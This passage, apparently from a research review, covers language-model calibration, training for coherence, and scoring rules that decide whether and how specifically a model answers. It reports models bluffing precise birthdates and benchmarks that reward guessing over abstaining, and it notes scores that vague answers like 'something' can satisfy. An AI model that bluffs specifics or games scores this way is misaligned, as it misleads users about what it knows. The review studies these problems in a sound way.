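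Dragonevskiy mainly proposes training the model against a bettor. When fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, he added to the training penalty the profit a bettor could guarantee on pairs consisting of either a claim and its negation or the same claim in Russian and English. In the first experiment, this almost eliminated the profit on negations, but two of the four runs produced useless models. Some models gave everything a credence of 0.5, while others gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

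The next experiment added a Brier penalty for claims whose truth was known. These are the average results of ten runs, with a later comparison that used the Brier penalty alone:

| Certain profit | Ordinary fine-tuning | Brier penalty only | Brier and betting penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Russian and English | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The betting penalty clearly helps, since the Brier penalty alone did not improve consistency between languages. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8 percent with both penalties and 83.2 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, so coherence did not reduce accuracy. Two of the ten runs still failed the stability test, one of them only narrowly. With the same settings, one of four runs of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed.

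It is less clear whether the training teaches a model to respect entailment. Dragonevskiy did not train on chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C", but the profit on them fell from 0.0036 in the original model to 0.0015. On conjunctions, where "A and B" entails "A", the profit in the first experiment stayed at about 0.07 after fine-tuning. All the claims came from sentence templates, so nobody knows whether the gains would carry over to free text.

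### Coherent but wrong

A Dutch book cannot correct a false belief. Dragonevskiy points out that someone who bets only on logical relations has no guaranteed profit against a coherent flat-earther. Similarly, a model that is certain a musician was born in Warsaw can be coherent even if she was born in Kyiv.

Coherent credences can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues note that a model could pass all their tests by giving each of the three labels 1/3 and each label's negation 2/3, whatever the text. A model with a credence of 0.5 in everything would pass any test that only compares a claim with its negation or with a claim it entails, but it would fail on the four cities, where its credences would sum to 2.

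More coherent models have tended to be more accurate. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings for coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But this relationship does not always hold when developers train for coherence itself. In Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs, models trained this way contradicted themselves less than before, yet did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons.

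## Choosing how specific an answer to give

The model in the birthplace example can guess "Kyiv", give the safer answer "Ukraine", hedge with "probably Kyiv", or say that it doesn't know. Hempel's and Levi's rules rank these options in theory, but language models learn which to prefer from training and grading. Several recent systems try to match the level of detail to the model's confidence.

### What each answer tells the listener

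The answer "Kyiv" rules out more possibilities than "Ukraine", but by the model's credences it has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for "Ukraine".

"Probably Kyiv" vaguely describes the model's credence and rules out no city. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) points out that nobody knows exactly how much confidence "likely" or "I guess" expresses, and that even "an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is rather than how often such answers are right. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) adds that a hedge doesn't show which detail is in doubt. "Probably March 10, 1879" could reflect doubt about the day, the month or the year. Likewise, "probably Kyiv" doesn't show whether the main alternative is Odesa or Warsaw. A model can avoid this by hedging only the uncertain part. "In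 Ukraine, probably in Kyiv" asserts the country, which has a credence of 0.9, and hedges the city, which has a credence of 0.56 if the country is right.

Jiang and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a claim that leaves every possibility open, as "Europe" does here. But a listener also learns something about the model from "I don't know", and here they would be misled, because the model is fairly sure of the country.

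A true answer can mislead in the same way if it is coarser than it needs to be. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, observe that people fit the detail of an answer to what they know. Asked when someone was born, a parent gives the full date, a person who has only heard of a celebrity gives the year or the decade, and a stranger gives no date. Listeners can rely on this habit, so if a model is 99 percent sure of Kyiv but says "Ukraine", the listener will reasonably but wrongly conclude that it doesn't know the city, and may look elsewhere for the answer. The listener would not draw this conclusion after asking only for the country.

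A specific guess can mislead readers about how much the model knows. In December 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, and its answers included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". The answers agree on the year, which is correct, but anyone who saw only one of them would assume that the model also knew the day.

### Grading that rewards a guess

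*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models keep guessing because most benchmarks reward it. The usual grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probability the model assigns to its answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper grade this way. The tenth can give some credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a passable answer with an invented detail.

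If the answer key for the birthplace question lists only the city, "Kyiv" has an expected score of 0.5, while "Ukraine" and "I don't know" both get 0. "Kyiv" would still be the best answer at a credence of 0.05, as long as every other city had less. This scoring encourages models to be specific as well as to guess rather than abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe typical bluffs as specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would be honest. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

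OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy alone, but it makes almost three times as many errors. Subtracting even a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking.

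Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (Their paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the probability of being right is above t.

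Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models in a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave the safeguard out.

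The confidence target determines whether to answer, but not how specific the answer should be. Suppose that t is 0.75 and that the grader accepts any true answer. "Kyiv" then has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, "Ukraine" has 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and "Europe" has 1, so the least informative answer scores highest. Kalai and colleagues say that the model should give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident, which here would be "Kyiv or Odesa". That is a sensible aim, but the penalty doesn't define "useful". They acknowledge that dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy".

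### Answer keys with several levels

Yona and colleagues built such levels into the answer key, a method they call multi-granularity question answering. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the key lists Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England, from finest to coarsest. A language model wrote the coarser answers for 12,452 existing questions, using descriptions from the public database Wikidata. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness is

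e^(−λ(i − 1)) for a match at level i, and 0 for no match.

If "Kyiv" is at level 1 and "Ukraine" at level 2, their expected scores are 0.5 and 0.9 × e^(−λ), so "Ukraine" is the better answer when λ is below 0.59. The developer has to choose λ, as with Levi's degree of boldness. The formula also doesn't account for how much broader each level is than the last, so the step from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex has the same effect as the step from Essex to England.

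To keep empty answers out of the answer key, Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it without knowing whom the question is about. For example, "Earth" is trivial for any question about a birthplace. This is a practical test for tautologies, but in a hand-checked sample of 124 questions, 6 percent still had a trivial answer in the key, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer.

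They also proposed DRAG, which produces coarser answers by sampling several answers and asking a language model what the samples have in common. For the Mark Bils dates, the shared answer would be "1958". When a match at any level of detail counted as correct, DRAG raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average. Some increase was inevitable, because a coarser answer is easier to get right, but DRAG also balanced accuracy and informativeness better than methods that could only answer or abstain.

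DRAG has trouble with outliers. In the earlier sample of ten answers about the musician, nine implied "Ukraine" and one was "Warsaw". All ten have only "Europe" in common, so if the aggregating model followed its instructions strictly, it would answer "Europe" because of the single "Warsaw".

### Conformal linguistic calibration

Jiang and colleagues let the final claim cover only some of the sampled answers, and use questions with known answers to find out how many it has to cover. In their main experiments, Llama 3 8B answers each question 100 times. A language model lists the distinct answers, and a program counts how often each occurs. The language model starts with the most frequent answer and repeatedly adds the most similar remaining ones, producing a series of nested sets. For each set, it writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it.

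If the samples matched the credences in the birthplace example, the sets would be:

| Set of answers | Samples covered | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 50 | Kyiv |
| Kyiv, Odesa | 80 | Kyiv or Odesa |
| Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv | 90 | Ukraine |
| All four cities | 100 | Europe |

Each claim entails the one below it. Jiang and colleagues add answers by similarity rather than frequency, because a set of unrelated answers is hard to sum up in a single coarser claim. Asked when Brexit happened, a model might answer "2020" most often, then "2016", then "2019". The program would still add "2019" before "2016".

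The developer then needs a threshold, the number of samples that the claim must cover. At a threshold of 85, the model in the example would say "Ukraine". To choose the threshold, Jiang and colleagues use a statistical method called Learn-Then-Test. For each candidate threshold, it starts from the hypothesis that the error rate is above some limit ε, and accepts the threshold only if the results on the calibration questions reject that hypothesis. This gives the guarantee

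P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the risk that the calibration questions were unrepresentative by bad luck. The method doesn't assume that a higher threshold always means fewer errors. Jiang and colleagues need this freedom, because nothing forces the language model to write claims that really do entail one another.

The guarantee covers the average over questions like those used for calibration, so a system with a 10 percent error rate could be right about every famous person and wrong about every obscure one. Accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range on held-out questions from SimpleQA and Natural Questions. On SimpleQA it was also close to the lower limit, so the method did not make answers much vaguer than the guarantee required.

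However, the guarantee does not require answers to be specific. Jiang and colleagues instruct their grader not to penalize general answers, so it accepts "something" when the right answer is "lion", and "somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A system could therefore satisfy any limit on errors by always answering "something".

The final experiment shows the effect of this. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the rewritten claims to adjust single sentences from biographies to a required level of confidence. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. At a middle level, it changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994", which is what one would want. At the highest level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". That gives the reader almost no information,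 and it doesn't follow from the original sentence, because May 8 is an ordinary birthday.

Other rewrites fail differently. One changed the number of one-day matches that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played to "a positive integer", which is true but uninformative. Another changed a sentence about Tim Whitnall's date of birth to say that "there is no available information" about it. Here the model turned its own uncertainty into a claim about what anyone can find out, which is false if any reliable biography gives the date.

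### Coarsening a long answer claim by claim

A biography contains many claims, and a model's confidence may be high for most of them. Refusing to write the biography would withhold those claims along with the uncertain ones. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes selective abstraction, which adjusts the specificity of each claim separately.

The model writes its answer, splits it into single claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less and less specific versions, ending with no claim, and states its confidence in those too. It keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, then joins the selected claims into a new text. With a threshold of 0.85, "born in Kyiv" would become "born in Ukraine" if the model's confidence was below 0.85 for the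 first and above it for the second.

Goren and colleagues measure the result's risk and coverage. Risk is the share of claims for which a fact-checking program finds no support in Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original answer's information that the new text keeps. A higher threshold lowers both, so they plot risk against coverage and compare the areas under the curves. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information.

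In tests of five models, selective abstraction reduced the area by 20.7 percent on average for 183 biography requests and 13.2 percent for 76 questions on other subjects, compared with deleting uncertain claims. The largest reduction was 35.61 percent, for GPT-5.2 on biographies.

Goren and colleagues also let the models rewrite each uncertain claim freely, without a chain of versions. Selective abstraction beat free rewriting by only 7.1 and 8.3 percent on average, and did slightly worse in one of the ten comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from replacing uncertain claims with coarser ones instead of deleting them, and less from the chain.

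### Information scores are inf on another scale

To calculate coverage, Goren and colleagues need a number for the information in each claim. They ask how many things of the same kind the claim is true of:

information = 1 − log(number it is true of) ÷ log(number of all things of that kind).

Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people at the time of the query, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

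This score is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf, rescaled so that a claim true of exactly one person scores 1. If everyone on the list has equal weight, the logical probability of "born in London" is 20,313 ÷ 12,352,844, and its inf is 9.25 bits. A claim true of exactly one person has an inf of 23.56 bits, so "born in London" scores 9.25 ÷ 23.56 = 0.39. "Born in England" has an inf of 6.51 bits and scores 0.28.

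Ellinger and Groh rescale inf in a similar way. They divide how much an answer reduces uncertainty by how much the most specific answer would reduce it. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years, so a year scores 0.54 and a day scores 1. For places, they start from the 1,092 cities in their data. Naming a country typically leaves 32 of these cities and scores 0.51, while naming a continent scores 0.18.

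They then turn this score into a utility. A correct answer earns its information score, an error costs 1 point, and giving no answer earns 0. In the birthplace example, the information score is inf divided by 2 bits, the inf of a single city. The last three columns of the table give the expected utility for different penalties, of which Ellinger and Groh use the middle one:

| Answer | Credence | Information | Error costs 0 | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 |
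|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Kyiv or Odesa | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Ukraine | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Europe, or no answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the guess "Kyiv" scores best, as it does under ordinary benchmark grading. With a penalty of 3, giving no answer does. At Ellinger and Groh's penalty of 1, the best answer is "Kyiv or Odesa", with a score of 0.20. But their evaluation can't give that answer a positive score, because the program places every answer at one level of a fixed hierarchy, from city to continent, and "either A or B" has no level. A model trained or selected by this measure would learn to say "Ukraine" instead, which scores 0.09.

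The scores also depend on the list of cities, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures do. With Ellinger and Groh's own values for places, "Ukraine" would get 0.35 and "Europe" 0.18, because their list includes cities on other continents. "Kyiv" would stay at 0.

With a penalty of 1, the expected utility of an answer with credence P and information G is

P × G − (1 − P) = P × (1 + G) − 1.

The utility therefore ranks answers by their credence multiplied by a number between 1 and 2, much as Dorst and Mandelkern's formula does. A contradiction has a credence of 0 and ranks last, with a utility of −1. The formula implies that a model with 100 percent credence in the year should give the exact day only if its credence in the day is at least 77 percent, assuming its credence in the month is no higher than in the day.

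### Training models to adjust their detail

Ellinger and Groh wanted models to give the right amount of detail without sampling or rewriting each time. They asked four models for the dates and places of birth and death of up to 1,640 prominent people. Each model answered every training question 20 times, and a program found the most specific statement that at least 16 of the answers supported. If the dates differed but shared the year 1879, the training target was "1879". If the answers didn't agree enough, the target was usually "I don't know".

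This rule uses entailment well because it counts an answer of "Kyiv" towards "Ukraine". It therefore compares what belief-function theory calls the belief in each claim with a minimum of 0.8. For the ten answers about the musician, it would select "Ukraine", with a belief of 0.9, despite the one answer of "Warsaw".

A small part of the training used questions from Yona and colleagues' dataset. For these questions, the target was the most specific correct answer that the model rated above 20 wrong ones, provided the model also recognized all the coarser answers.

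The table gives the average utility on people who were not in the training data. "Best fixed level" means cutting the untrained model's answers to a single level, such as the year, which Ellinger and Groh chose afterwards to give the highest possible score:

| Model | Dates: before | After | Best fixed level | Places: before | After | Best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
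| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The three smaller models improved on both kinds of question and did at least as well as the best fixed level, which is good evidence that they learned more than just to give vaguer answers. All four models were also more likely to make an answer less specific when their original confidence in it was low, even on datasets that Ellinger and Groh had not used for training.

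Training improved Gemma's score on dates, though by less than always stopping at the year would have, and slightly lowered its score on places. Without any training, an instruction to give a broader answer when unsure raised its score on places to 0.33. On new types of question, training raised Gemma's accuracy from 25 to 36 percent, but the untrained model's answers were still rated better far more often in Ellinger and Groh's comparison. In most of those cases, the untrained model had abstained and the trained one had answered wrongly. Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring the same 80 percent agreement from every model led Gemma to answer too often.

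Agreement among samples doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Gemma gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's year of birth in all 20 samples, and the trained model also answered "1898", but he was born in 1893. The method worked as intended when the samples disagreed only about details. For example, the untrained Gemma said that the director David Lean died on 20 April 1991, while the trained model said "in April 1991", which is correct.

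The gains depend heavily on the penalty for errors. Ellinger and Groh recalculated the scores with no penalty for errors and found that training lowered the score for places in all four models and the score for dates in Qwen. The untrained models are better in those cases for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is no worse than no answer.

### Rewarding only content, or only accuracy

The paradox that a contradiction has the most content is a practical problem for a score that measures information but ignores truth. In Goren and colleagues' formula, as with inf, a claim that is true of nobody has infinite information, though a count of zero may just mean that Wikidata lacks an entry.

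The problem is milder in long answers, but easier to overlook. Goren and colleagues add up the information in each claim after removing duplicates. Suppose a biography says that the musician was born in Kyiv, and three paragraphs later mentions her native Odesa. With inf divided by 2 bits, each claim scores 1, so the contradictory biography gets 2 points for the birthplace and a consistent one gets 1. A model rewarded for this total would benefit from adding details whether or not they were consistent. The total is also too high when one claim entails another. "Born in London" and "born in England" add up to 0.67 if the program keeps both, though the second adds no information to the first.

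If a score rewards only accuracy, vague answers score best. Replacing every date LFM gave with its century raised its accuracy from 14 to 87 percent, more than training achieved, but its utility was only 0.03. Ellinger and Groh also compared the models' answers with generic ones such as "an author", ranking a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. By this ranking, the generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained.

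Goren and colleagues' risk measure has a similar weakness, because it counts claims regardless of their content. An answer with one false claim and one true one has a risk of 50 percent. Adding three true but nearly empty claims reduces the risk to 20 percent. Reporting coverage alongside risk shows how little such claims contribute, but does not penalize them.

### Contradictions between claims

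Checking claims one at a time catches a contradiction only indirectly. If the reference source is consistent and the checker makes no mistakes, "born in Kyiv" and "born in Odesa" cannot both pass, so at least one counts as an error. In an answer with twenty claims, one such error adds 5 percentage points to the risk, the same as a wrong middle name. The score doesn't show that the answer contradicts itself, which a reader could notice without a reference source.

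A model that filters its own claims must rely on its credence in each one, because it has no reference source. If its credences are coherent, a high threshold gives some protection against contradictions. If n claims cannot all be true, at least one is false in every possibility, so their probabilities of being false sum to at least 1. At least one claim therefore has a credence of no more than 1 − 1/n. Requiring a credence above 0.9 thus excludes every contradiction among ten or fewer claims.

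A threshold of 0.6 still excludes contradictions between two claims, but not among three. "She was born in 1950", "she died in 2000" and "she lived to be 60" can each have a credence of two thirds. Any two of them can be true together, but not all three.

This protection disappears if the model's credences are incoherent. Goren and colleagues rely on stated confidence, which was nearly always close to 1 in Matta and colleagues' tests. A model that is 95 percent confident of both "Kyiv" and "Odesa" will keep both. Goren and colleagues ask for the confidence in all of an answer's claims at once, which may help, but this made only one of two models more coherent in the earlier tests.

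Coarsening cannot create a contradiction as long as each new claim follows from the one it replaces, because every possibility that made the old claims true also makes the new ones true. It can even remove a contradiction, as when "Kyiv" and "Odesa" both become "Ukraine". But it has no effect if the detail it removes can still be inferred from the rest of the answer. If the first sentence now says "born in Ukraine" and a later one still mentions "her native Kyiv", the answer as a whole still implies that she was born in Kyiv. For this reason, Ellinger and Groh excluded from their training data sampled answers that contained other dates or places their rewriting would not have changed.

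To find contradictions directly, a program has to compare the claims with one another. Twenty claims form 190 pairs, which a classifier can check quickly. Checking pairs would find the conflict between Kyiv and Odesa, but not the one among the musician's birth, death and age, because any two of those claims are consistent with each other.
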